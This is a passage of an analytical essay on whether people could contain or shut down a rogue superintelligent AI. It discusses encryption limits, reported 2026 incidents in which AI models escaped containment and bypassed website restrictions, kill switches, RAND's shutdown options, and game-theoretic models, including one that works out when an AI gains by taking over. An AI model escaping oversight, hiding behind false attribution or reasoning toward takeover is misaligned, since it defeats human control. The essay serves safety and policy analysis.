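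Those weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, but a different discovery has raised doubts about the standards. The main ones rely on structured lattices, regular patterns of points in many dimensions. In November, Anthropic shared a quantum attack on some of these lattices with outside cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, explains that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations to break even the smallest keys in the standards. Older attacks are much faster, and even those are far out of reach. The worry is that larger keys of some kinds would add much less protection than people had believed, and CIRG expects the attack to improve.

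CIRG still recommends moving to the new standards. It also advises people to use the strongest versions they can, combine ciphers that rely on different mathematics, and design systems so that they can quickly replace a cipher that fails. To break a combination, AIvan would have to find a weakness in each cipher. This is probably the best protection available for ordinary traffic, but unlike Alice's pad, it depends on AIvan failing to find a way to break it.

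### Hard problems with easy cases

People sometimes argue that a superintelligence could not plan a takeover because the planning would involve NP-hard problems. A standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be given values that satisfy every condition on a list. Each condition involves three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Checking one combination of values is easy, but trying them all can take 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables.

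A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose answers are easy to check. "Fast" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most researchers believe no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem, though nobody has proved it.

Even if they are right, this only rules out a method that is fast in every case. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that an attacker can exploit a pattern in the particular case, accept an approximate answer, or find a way to avoid the problem. Engineers routinely use computers to solve problems like 3-SAT with many thousands of variables, because real circuits and timetables have a lot of structure. Finding the shortest route through many cities is also NP-hard, but for ordinary distances a fast method always finds a route at most 50% longer than the shortest.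 An AI planning to disable a power grid would not need the best possible plan either.

NP-hardness is therefore a poor basis for protecting a particular target. Cryptographers need problems where almost every randomly chosen case is hard, which is a much stronger requirement.

Beliefs about the worst cases can also be wrong. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that the time needed for the worst cases of such problems grows exponentially (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). Many other claims about which problems are hard depended on it. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published disproofs found by AI. The method in Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) even counts all the combinations that work, and a computer has checked the proof.

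The disproof has no direct practical use so far. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider) calculates that OpenAI's method just tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that the result does not provide a fast method for all NP-hard problems. But according to CIRG, researchers have already used the result to design new attacks on structured lattices that are slightly better in theory than exponential ones. A defender who relied on the hypothesis would have been safe in practice, but because the new methods are impractical rather than because the hypothesis is true.

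### How far ahead can anyone predict?

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so better measurements extend predictions only slightly. Suppose an error doubles every second, and an attacker needs to know where an object will be to within a metre. If the attacker measures its position to the nearest millimetre, the error reaches a metre after about 10 seconds, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. In general, with a starting error e and a tolerable error E, the prediction lasts:

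t = log₂(E / e) seconds

If the error in a prediction doubles every second, measuring to the nearest nanometre instead of the nearest millimetre extends the prediction by only about 20 seconds, because a millionfold improvement is about 2²⁰. Another millionfold improvement, to roughly the width of a proton, would add 20 more. Quantum uncertainty eventually prevents any further improvement, however intelligent the attacker is.

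In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos prevents some abilities from rising far above the human level. They note that weather simulations become less accurate than historical averages after about 10 days. Single neurons and small networks of them can also behave chaotically. Nobody knows how far this affects the whole brain, but Heninger and Johnson think it probably makes some human behaviour impossible to predict, which could make people harder to manipulate.

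Several readers replied that an agent can often control what it cannot predict. A good pinball player keeps the ball within reach of the flippers without calculating where it will be in a minute. In the example above, an attacker who measures the object to the nearest millimetre every second, and can nudge it back each time, keeps the error from growing much beyond two millimetres. The attacker's predictions still fail after 10 seconds, but it can keep control as long as it can watch and act. Manipulation works similarly, since a con artist can adjust to each answer or try someone else.

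Chaos therefore helps defenders most when an attacker has to commit to a plan it cannot adjust later. Defenders can create some of this uncertainty on purpose, for example by inspecting at random times. One reader also pointed out that defenders who react quickly can cancel an attacker's small nudges before they add up, though this helps less if the attacker is faster.

### Energy, experiments and the speed of light

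Physics rules out guessing a long enough encryption key by trying every possibility. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. If a computer erased just one bit for each value it tried, it would need all the energy the Sun emits in nearly 3 × 10²² years.

A quantum computer could find the key in about 2¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶, and a computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid Landauer's limit. But even 2¹²⁸ steps would take about 10 trillion years at a billion billion steps a second. Defenders therefore have good reason to be confident that nobody will guess the key, though a flaw in the cipher could make guessing unnecessary.

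An AI would also need experiments to develop new materials and machines, because exact calculations from the known laws of physics quickly become impossible. To describe 30 electrons on a grid with 10 points in each direction, a conventional computer would have to store about 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Physicists use approximations instead, which are often good enough to choose promising candidates but not to replace laboratory tests.

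Faster thinking does not shorten experiments, and running many at once does not help if each depends on the result of the last. In the discussion of *10 quick takes about AGI*, its writer accepts that even a superintelligence might need some trial and error to develop advanced nanotechnology, but thinks it could experiment quickly or cheaply. This seems plausible for small things that react fast, but less so for a power station or a chip factory, where the AI would have to build something large before it could test it.

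The speed of light gives people on Earth little protection. Light takes about a twentieth of a second to travel 10,000 km through optical fibre, so a controller that far away needs at least a tenth of a second to see something happen and respond. That is much less time than most people need to make a decision. But a simple safety device can be faster. A circuit breaker beside a generator could disconnect it before a distant AI had time to interfere, unless the AI had already tampered with the breaker or put a copy of itself in a computer nearby.

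### Which limits would help in practice?

Information theory gives the strongest protection, but only to a small number of secrets. A one-terabyte drive of random data could encrypt a billion messages of 1,000 characters each, so two government offices could protect all their urgent written messages for years after one delivery of the drive. If they also used split keys and message checks, they could make it very hard for an AI to read or forge an order to shut down a data centre. They would still need trustworthy equipment at both ends, and the AI could try to stop the order from arriving.

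Unbreakable encryption does not protect people from other kinds of attack. *10 quick takes about AGI* predicts that even a superintelligence could not break some ciphers, but asks why it would matter that an AI could not steal your bitcoin if it could take you and your computer apart. This is a fair objection to treating encryption as a general defence, but a weaker one to Vermeer and Heitzenrater's wider hypothesis, because taking people apart would also require energy, equipment and probably experiments.

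For attacks of that kind, the time needed to build and test things is probably the most useful limit. It affects any plan that needs new machines, including plans nobody has thought of. But it only delays the AI, so it helps if people notice what is happening and can respond. An AI that took over existing weapons or factories would avoid much of the delay.

Defenders also face delays, for example in moving to post-quantum cryptography. A US executive order of June 2026 gives government agencies until 2035 to finish the move, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). After the discoveries that AI companies reported later in the year, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their migration in the first half of 2027, instead of several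 years from now. These plans suggest that organisations can move much faster when they see a threat, though replacing old hardware in power stations and hospitals is likely to take longer than updating the systems of two software companies.

New encryption cannot protect encrypted data that adversaries have already copied. The NSA warns that they are collecting such data now so that they can read it once they have the means, as Sabin (2026) also reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*. A future AI that obtained those copies could start with years of private messages, including any passwords and network plans that were still in use.

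## Could an AI that has spread across the world be shut down?

Even a superintelligence would need time to build and test things, but that delay helps people only if they can use it to stop the AI. Stopping it is easy while it runs on a few known machines. In the September 2026 article *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Vermeer, who calls a local cut-off switch "probably technically trivial", because it can mean unplugging a cable, but calls doing the same on a global scale "an almost impossible thing to do".

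### An AI on known machines

Even the easy case can go wrong. In early September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had introduced new monitoring tools designed to alert safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff could not resolve an alert in that time, the tools would automatically pause the AI's work. Anthropic had built a similar system, which blocks anything that looks like an escape attempt and ends the task.

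On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline got around its restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot while working on a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models until it had checked its fixes and tested its safeguards further, and decided not to continue training the model involved.

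OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the company's safeguards from training to public release. OpenAI now trains models without an Internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the Internet anyway. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that, for research jobs, OpenAI has a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

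The 35 seconds cover only the last step. Someone or something first has to notice the problem and give the order, which took up to 18 minutes in September. A working halt system could have cut the total from nearly three hours to less than 20 minutes, but a halt cannot retrieve anything the model has already sent to other machines.

The September escape is fairly weak evidence about a hostile AI. The model does not seem to have resisted the shutdown, and it had no reported copies elsewhere. OpenAI owned the machines and could stop them at any time. The incident does show that an automatic safeguard can fail when people need it, so they also need a way to stop the machines by hand.

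### The argument over kill switches

British politicians were debating kill switches in the same month. Members of the House of Lords wanted one for powerful AI in the United Kingdom, as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The government refused, and the Cabinet Office said on 11 September that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). A few days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence, but the government did not think this was the right approach either (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

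Kokotajlo understood why the government had refused. In his view, reported in Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026), one country cannot switch off AI without the cooperation of the companies that provide it and whoever runs the infrastructure that carries it. He expects a purely national switch to be largely ineffective.

This is a good reason not to rely on a British switch, but having one could still be useful. It could not shut down an AI running in Virginia, but it could stop that AI from using British computers. It might also give hospitals and power companies a reason to practise working without AI, as they would have to in any wider shutdown.

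In the United States, a bipartisan bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their products. According to Hall, the bill was still in committee in mid-September. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had just suggested making kill switches mandatory.

Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggests building the control into the chips in data centres. Each chip would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. An AI could block a signal that orders chips to stop, but blocking these messages would shut down the chips it runs on. To keep running, it would have to forge the messages, which good encryption could make very hard, or get control of whoever sends them.

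Nitzberg's design also has drawbacks. Chips already in use do not have it, so it would take years to cover most of the world's computing power. Anyone able to interrupt the signal could also shut down every data centre that depended on it, including any running AIs that were defending people.

Other researchers doubt that "switch" is the right word. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School thinks of the switch as a set of actions to stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, which will work only if companies have decided beforehand how to respond. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, thinks the idea of a single switch is too simple for such a complicated set of connected technologies.

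Vermeer is more worried about incentives. He thinks companies have little reason to use a shutdown switch, even when it would be trivial to build, because a shutdown interrupts their business and helps their competitors. Suppose a shutdown would cost a company $10 million, and a real escape would cost the company $1 billion and the world $1 trillion. The company would protect itself by shutting down whenever the chance of a real escape is above 1%, but to protect the world it should shut down whenever the chance is above 0.001%. If companies follow their own interests, they will ignore many warnings that the rest of the world would want them to act on.

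### Nuclear explosions in space

In his RAND paper of November 2025, Vermeer looks for worldwide measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice against an AI that had already spread. He excludes bombing power stations and data centres one by one, or attacking them with microwave weapons, because he thinks these would be difficult on a global scale.

The most drastic measure he examines is to set off nuclear weapons in space to destroy the computers that the AI runs on. People on the ground would not feel the blast or heat, but each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse over a very large area. The fast part of the pulse creates sudden high voltages in wires, which can burn out connected electronics. A slower part can damage the power grid.

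A single explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area would get less than half the maximum strength. Only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of South Korea, would get more than three-quarters. Using a more powerful weapon would not help much, because the strength of the pulse levels off. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States at that strength. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take:

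0.1 × 150,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 explosions

These explosions could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between pulses, though nobody knows exactly how long. An AI that noticed the first few might use the gap to move its work elsewhere or disconnect its machines, since equipment can be less vulnerable when switched off.

Buildings would protect many of the computers. A building with metal walls and no windows reduces the pulse to about a tenth of its strength, and concrete and masonry also weaken it. Vermeer thinks large data centres may be especially well shielded. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity, which would help against the pulse. Equipment attached to long cables is the most vulnerable, so the explosions might damage the power grid more than the AI's computers.

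There is little direct evidence about how much equipment would fail. In 1962, an American nuclear test 400 km above the Pacific put out some street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away, but electronics have changed enormously since then. Laboratory tests can show how a particular device reacts, but Vermeer doubts that anyone could know the overall effect without setting off a real pulse.

Damaging the grid would hurt the AI if it used the same electricity as everyone else. But it would also cut power to water pumps, hospitals, telephones and the computers people would need to keep fighting. Vermeer argues that the attack would make sense only if it did more harm to the AI's plans than to humanity's efforts to survive. An AI with shielded robots, backup copies and its own solar panels might recover before people did.

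The explosions could also start a nuclear war. They would look to other nuclear powers like the start of an American first strike, because a pulse that cripples communications is a natural way to begin one. Vermeer thinks even allies might retaliate unless the United States had convinced them of its intentions beforehand. Convincing them would take time and cooperation, so the United States could hardly use this option alone and at short notice.

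If people knew where the AI was, they could cut the power to those data centres or regions and would have little reason to set off the explosions. Otherwise, they would have to cover a large part of the world and hope that the pulse reached every important machine. Vermeer concludes that electromagnetic pulses may not be a viable way to fight a rogue AI.

### Shutting down the Internet

A global Internet shutdown would be less destructive. It would aim to stop the AI from copying itself to more machines and its existing copies from working together. This would be difficult because the Internet has no centre. It consists of many thousands of separate networks, which exchange information with their neighbours about the addresses they can reach. If one connection fails, the networks can usually reroute traffic automatically.

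Vermeer considers interfering with the system that finds these paths, with the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and with the physical connections. All of them have so many backups that a complete shutdown looks unlikely:

| Part of the Internet | Approximate number | What would keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Independent networks | 200,000 | Smaller and private networks, if the largest ones stopped carrying traffic |
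| Organisations that run the top level of the directory | 12, with nearly 2,000 copies of their servers | Local copies of the directory, and any connection that uses numerical addresses |
| Exchange points, where networks connect to one another | 1,000 to 1,500 | Private connections between networks |
| Submarine cables, in use or planned | 600 | Connections within each country, and satellites |

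Stopping the internet's path-finding system would require controlling nearly all the largest network companies at once. Most of them are probably outside the United States, and there is no official list. When one of these companies, CenturyLink, had a major failure in August 2020, worldwide traffic fell by only a few per cent. If they all stopped together, most people would lose access to nearly everything online. But Vermeer thinks a highly capable AI might be able to set up new routes through machines it controlled.

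The directory is the easiest part for the United States to reach. Nine of the 12 organisations have their headquarters there, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. But many computers keep copies of directory information, so most searches for an address would keep working for up to about a day. After that, the shutdown could do a lot of harm to people and almost none to the AI, because people use names to avoid remembering long numbers, which a computer program can easily store.

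Physical disconnection is harder for an AI to get around. Undersea cables carry more than 99% of the traffic between continents, and a few exchange points handle a disproportionate share of international traffic. Vermeer thinks that closing the 10 to 20 most important exchange points, along with key groups of cables, would probably disrupt a large majority of Internet traffic. But disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and almost unanimous agreement between governments. He considers this infeasible with today's Internet.

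A partial shutdown might still be useful, because an AI needs much faster connections to copy itself than to send instructions. Suppose a copy takes up one terabyte. Sending it would take a little over two hours over a connection that carries a billion bits a second, but three months over one 1,000 times slower. The slower connection could still carry more than 100 messages of 1,000 characters every second, which is plenty for organising an attack. Cutting most of the capacity could therefore greatly slow the AI's spread, but do much less to stop its existing copies from cooperating.

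Shutting down the Internet would also do great harm. Banks, emergency services, armed forces and the control systems of power and water companies all use it. People would also have to organise the hunt for the AI without the Internet. A government could reduce the harm by giving essential services separate connections and making them practise working offline, but it would need to start long before the crisis.

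### Sending other AIs after it

People could leave the network running and use it to send AI tools after the rogue AI. Vermeer describes two kinds of tool. Each kind would break into computers and spread from one to another.

Edward Geist, a colleague of Vermeer's at RAND, proposed "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and keep those machines busy with useless calculations. The purpose would be to leave the rogue AI too little computing power to carry out its plans. The vermin would not have to identify the AI or understand those plans, which makes them attractive against an opponent that people cannot predict.

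They would take computing power from everyone else as well as from the rogue AI. They would also need to keep changing themselves to survive the rogue AI's attempts to remove them, which would make them hard for people to remove afterwards. Their designers could include an off switch, but the rogue AI might find it and use it. Vermeer treats the switch as optional for this reason, and because cleaning up might matter less to people than surviving.

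"Hunter/killer" AIs would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. They could do less damage to ordinary computers than vermin would, but they would have to recognise and defeat an opponent that was trying to hide. Vermeer suspects that people may not be able to make hunters strong enough for this and still control them. Requiring the hunters to ask permission before acting might make them too slow, but without that requirement they might become a second rogue AI.

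The hunters' main advantage would be resources. The rogue AI might have only the computers it could steal, while governments could give the hunters entire data centres. Under the contest success function used earlier, with r set to 1, hunters a tenth as effective as the rogue AI would have an even chance against it if they had ten times its computing power. Extra computing power could therefore make up for restrictions that made the hunters ten times less effective, but probably not 1,000 times less effective. The hunters would also lose their advantage if the rogue AI had taken over the data centres first.

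Something similar has happened on a small scale. In 2003, an unknown programmer released Welchia, a program that spread across the Internet by itself, removed a harmful program called Blaster and installed the security update that Blaster's victims had missed. But Welchia's constant search for more computers overloaded networks, including one belonging to the US Navy and Marine Corps. A built-in expiry date limited the problem. Welchia caused serious damage even though Blaster, which could not adapt or fight back, was a far easier opponent than a rogue AI would be.

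Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other measures, though they remain highly speculative. He suggests combining several measures, perhaps sending hunters first, then restricting the Internet to stop the rogue AI from spreading again, and keeping nuclear explosions as a last resort. The order matters because the hunters would need the Internet to reach the rogue AI and data centres to run on, so people could not easily use them after damaging either.

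### Containing the AI and getting rid of it

An Internet shutdown could contain an AI, but it would not remove a single copy. People would still have to find the copies and delete them, and they would need to be extremely thorough. Suppose that they have a 99% chance of destroying each copy, independently of the others. With n copies, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99ⁿ:

| Number of copies | Chance of destroying all, at 99% each | Chance of destroying all, at 99.9% each |
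|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 0.005% |

If humans had a 99% chance of destroying each of 1,000 copies, about ten would survive. If the survivors could double their number every day, there would be 1,000 again within a week. The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because copies of one AI may share a weakness, and a method that worked on one might work on nearly all of them. But the AI would have good reason to make its copies different from one another, or to store some where no network could reach them.

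Storing a copy of an AI is much easier than running one. A terabyte fits on an ordinary disk, which someone could leave in a drawer for years. The copy would be very hard to find there, and an Internet shutdown would not affect it. But it cannot run until somebody loads it onto a suitable computer, and a very large model needs a lot of specialised chips to run at a useful speed. Far fewer places have those chips than have disks.

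It might therefore be more realistic to keep the AI weak than to get rid of it. If governments controlled all the large collections of advanced chips, the surviving copies might have to run slowly on scattered machines, where they could do less harm and the people hunting them would have a bigger advantage. Governments would have to maintain this control indefinitely, and it would become less effective if the AI found ways to run on simpler hardware. It would also depend on every government keeping its own data centres secure.

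### Knowing who is attacking

Before choosing any of these measures, a government would need to know that it was fighting an AI. RAND explored this problem in the exercise mentioned earlier, in which participants played senior US officials. It ran the scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations.

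Each two-hour run dealt with a near-future crisis. In the first half, the players learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that similar attacks were happening around the world. Nobody told them who was responsible. The second half was set a week later, after investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that were out of control, spreading worldwide and taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

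The players wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall any Chinese move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They could not do all of this at once, because a military build-up against China would make close cooperation with it very difficult.

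An AI that understood this could gain a great deal by making its attack look like the work of a foreign government. It might not have to fool anyone completely, since doubt about who was responsible could be enough to prevent the cooperation that a global shutdown would need. The week between the two halves of the exercise would also give an AI a long time to keep spreading.

Real incidents have taken much longer than a week to come to light. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for health statistics in June 2026, but the authorities did not hear about it until September. The research organisation Transluce also reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed that those agents were its own when TechSpot published its article in late September.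 Neither case involved an ongoing disaster that would have made people hurry, but the agents had probably not tried very hard to hide who they were.

The RAND players wanted to disconnect the most dangerous machines and the most vulnerable infrastructure, but had no list of either. They thought that even with such a list, the US government would have little ability to shut down robots, vehicles and industrial systems on a large scale. Private companies own most of these systems, and many of the robots come from abroad. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines, because an AI that controlled a machine's software could ignore an order to stop.

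Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread as far as it had in the scenario. This is weak evidence that a real response would fail, since RAND's researchers decided how far the AI had spread and the players had only two hours. The game is better evidence of how prepared the government was. Players who had held senior government positions did not know of a plan for this kind of emergency, and RAND lists a detailed response plan among the players' main priorities.

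### Preparing to shut it down

The players identified some measures worth taking whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, strengthening the defences of military communications and essential services, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These measures are much less destructive than a global shutdown, and a government can take them without accusing anyone. They would also help against an ordinary cyberattack, which makes them easier to justify to people who doubt that an AI will ever go rogue.

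Preparation could also remove the need for one country to act alone. Vermeer considered only measures that the United States could take at short notice, because a crisis might leave no time to negotiate. If governments and companies had agreed on a plan beforehand, many of them could cut off their own data centres and networks at the same time. Each would know where its machines were and which hospitals and power stations depended on them. No one would need to set off a nuclear weapon over another country or seize control of its network companies.

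Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures and that governments help protect model weights, the files that make up a trained AI. Protecting the weights is especially useful because an AI that cannot copy them out of a building stays where people can unplug it. The protection has to work against the AI itself as well as human thieves, and the escapes of 2026 suggest that companies cannot yet be sure it will.

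A joint plan would still depend on all the important countries carrying it out. A government might keep its data centres running because it doubted the warning, or because it hoped to gain an advantage while its rivals were offline. If the AI could reach those data centres, it could recover there. Governments would therefore need ways to check, without the Internet, that others had switched theirs off.

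## When does it pay the weaker side to strike first?

Governments with a good shutdown plan would still have to decide when to use it. People would probably have their best chance of stopping an AI while it ran on a few known machines, but they would then have the least evidence that it was dangerous. If they waited for proof, they might become the weaker side. A side in that position might strike first because it fears an imminent attack (pre-emption) or because it fears growing weaker (prevention). Research on the causes of war covers both motives.

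### Fear of a surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two rational opponents could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. A later edition of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar expects him to. These fears would seem to build on each other until someone fires.

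Schelling found that two sides' fears of a surprise attack do not build on each other until both attack, if both sides calculate coolly and know the basic risks. Suppose that peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and suffering a surprise attack −0.5. Each side also has some chance of attacking by mistake or out of madness after deciding not to. If that chance is 20%, choosing peace is worth 0.64 on average and choosing to attack is worth 0.4, so both sides wait. If it is 80%, choosing peace is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack at once. The threshold is 50%. Below it, neither side has a reason to attack and each knows that the other has none, so thinking further about what the other side expects does not give either a reason.

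Each side's fear adds to the other's when people act out of nervousness or rely on a warning system that makes mistakes. Radar operators may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse, and an alarm set to miss fewer planes will react to more seagulls. A side that becomes more worried and makes its alarm more sensitive is therefore more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the other side a reason to make its own alarm more sensitive.

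People who monitor an AI face the same trade-off. If they shut it down at the slightest sign of trouble, they will shut down more harmless systems, and an AI trying to keep running will have more reason to disable their monitoring. Schelling proposed that each side visibly limit its own ability to surprise the other, or even pay for better warning systems on both sides. An AI trying to avoid conflict could show people how to monitor it more accurately, and people could promise to pause an AI and investigate before deleting it.

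James Fearon, the political scientist who doubted that easy attack leads to more wars, also doubts that fear of this kind causes many. His 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* argues that if neither side wants to attack first, they should be able to negotiate a way out. Peace is harder to secure between two gunslingers who each want to shoot the other in the back, even if both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, because neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. In Fearon's model, no peaceful deal is safe if the advantage of attacking first is greater than the two sides' combined costs of war. For example, if war costs each side a tenth of what is at stake, no deal is safe once attacking first improves the chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. Similar reasoning appears in debates about nuclear first strikes, and in the "dark forest" argument that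 civilisations in space should destroy any others they find.

Between humans and an AI, the advantage of acting first could easily exceed that limit. People may only have to cut the power if they act first, but an AI that acts first may copy itself to places where nobody can do that. But Fearon points out that European leaders did not reason like the gunslingers even in July 1914, when they held extreme views about the value of attacking first. He thinks the expectation of growing weaker has caused more wars than the advantage of striking first.

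### Fear of growing weaker

War is destructive, so there is usually some deal that both sides would prefer to it. Suppose that one side has a 60% chance of winning everything, and that war would lose each side the equivalent of 10% of what is at stake. The first side can expect 50% from a war and the second 30%, so both would do better with any deal that gave the first side between 50% and 70%.

Such a deal can fail if one side is growing stronger. That side may promise to be generous later, but it cannot bind itself to keep the promise and will have no reason to when the time comes. This is called the commitment problem. In Fearon's account, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect the other side to attack. This can happen even when neither side is mistaken about the other's strength or intentions.

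Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out when this leads to war. In a simplified version, everything at stake is worth 1, with the future accounting for d and the present for 1 − d. The declining side wins with probability p₁ if it fights now and p₂ if it fights later. War would do damage worth c to the declining side and k to its opponent.

If the declining side fights now, it can expect p₁ − c. If it keeps the peace, it can at best have everything for the present, which is worth 1 − d. Later, its opponent could expect 1 − p₂ − k from a war and would never accept a deal worth less. The most that the declining side can hope for later is whatever remains:

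1 − (1 − p₂ − k) = p₂ + k

Fighting now therefore pays when:

p₁ − c > (1 − d) + d(p₂ + k)

Suppose humans have a 90% chance of beating an AI now and a 5% chance later, each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, and d is 0.9. Fighting now is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80 to humans. The best peace the AI can credibly promise is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.235, so humans should fight. But if humans would lose 0.7 by fighting, perhaps because they would have to shut down most of the world's power grids, fighting is worth only 0.20, so they should wait and make the best deal they can.

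This calculation favours peace, because it assumes the AI will later give up as much as it can without preferring war. In Fearon's model, the stronger side sets the terms and gives up only what it must. Humans with a 5% chance of winning a war that cost them 0.1 would have nothing to gain by fighting, so the AI could take everything. Peace would then be worth only 0.1 to humans, and they would do better to fight now even at a cost of 0.7.

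The speed of the change also matters. When the future counts for nearly everything, the condition becomes:

p₁ − p₂ > c + k

The declining side gains from striking first only if its chance of winning would otherwise fall by more than the combined costs of war. If the costs are 0.1 for each side, a sudden fall from 90% to 5% meets this condition. If the same fall comes in 17 steps of five percentage points, no single step meets it. Powell concludes that war results from large, rapid shifts in power. Humans could therefore lose nearly all their power to AI gradually, without ever reaching a moment when fighting was better than accepting the next deal.

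### What if the AI is harmless?

So far, the calculation has assumed that humans know the AI is hostile. Suppose instead that there is a chance h that it is harmless. If they leave a harmless AI alone, they keep everything, which is worth 1. If they attack it, they win easily but still pay the cost of the attack, so they get 1 − c. With W for the value of the best peace with a hostile AI, attacking pays when:

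(1 − h)(p₁ − c) + h(1 − c) > (1 − h)W + h

This simplifies to:

h < (p₁ − c − W) / (p₁ − W)

With the same numbers as before, W is 0.235 and the result depends heavily on the cost:

| Cost of attacking (c) | Value of fighting a hostile AI | Attack unless the chance that the AI is harmless is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | Never worth attacking |

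People should be willing to stop an AI on a slight suspicion if that only means unplugging one building, but they should want to be fairly sure before shutting down the global Internet. Stopping an AI becomes more disruptive as the AI spreads, so people may gather better evidence over time and still not have enough to justify acting.

The table leaves out the benefits that a harmless AI would have provided. If those are large, people should be slower to attack than the table suggests. But people can often pause an AI, examine it and switch it on again, which gives up much less than destroying it. A pause is therefore easier to justify than an attack, as long as the pause works and the AI has not left copies elsewhere.

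### A model of the AI's choice

The calculations above take the human side's point of view. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, starts with an AI that must decide whether to fight the people who control it. The AI earns a reward of 1 at each step, and there is a chance s at each step that humans will shut it down for good. A reward one step later counts for g times as much as a reward now. The AI can keep cooperating or it can take over, which costs it C but always succeeds and ends the danger of a shutdown. If it always cooperates, it can expect:

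1 / (1 − g(1 − s))

If it takes over immediately, it can expect:

g / (1 − g) − C

With g at 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, cooperating is worth about 50 steps' reward and taking over is worth 99 − C, where C is the reward lost by taking over. The AI should therefore take over if C is below about 49. A less patient AI, with g at 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown at each step, should do so only if C is below about 3.7. With g at 0.5 and a 50% chance of shutdown at each step, an AI should cooperate even if C is zero.

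Saklakov then lets the humans choose too. They can trust the AI or try to shut it down first:

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| Humans trust the AI | Humans: high. AI: high | Humans: very low. AI: the full value of taking over |
| Humans strike first | Humans: moderate. AI: zero | Humans: low. AI: low |

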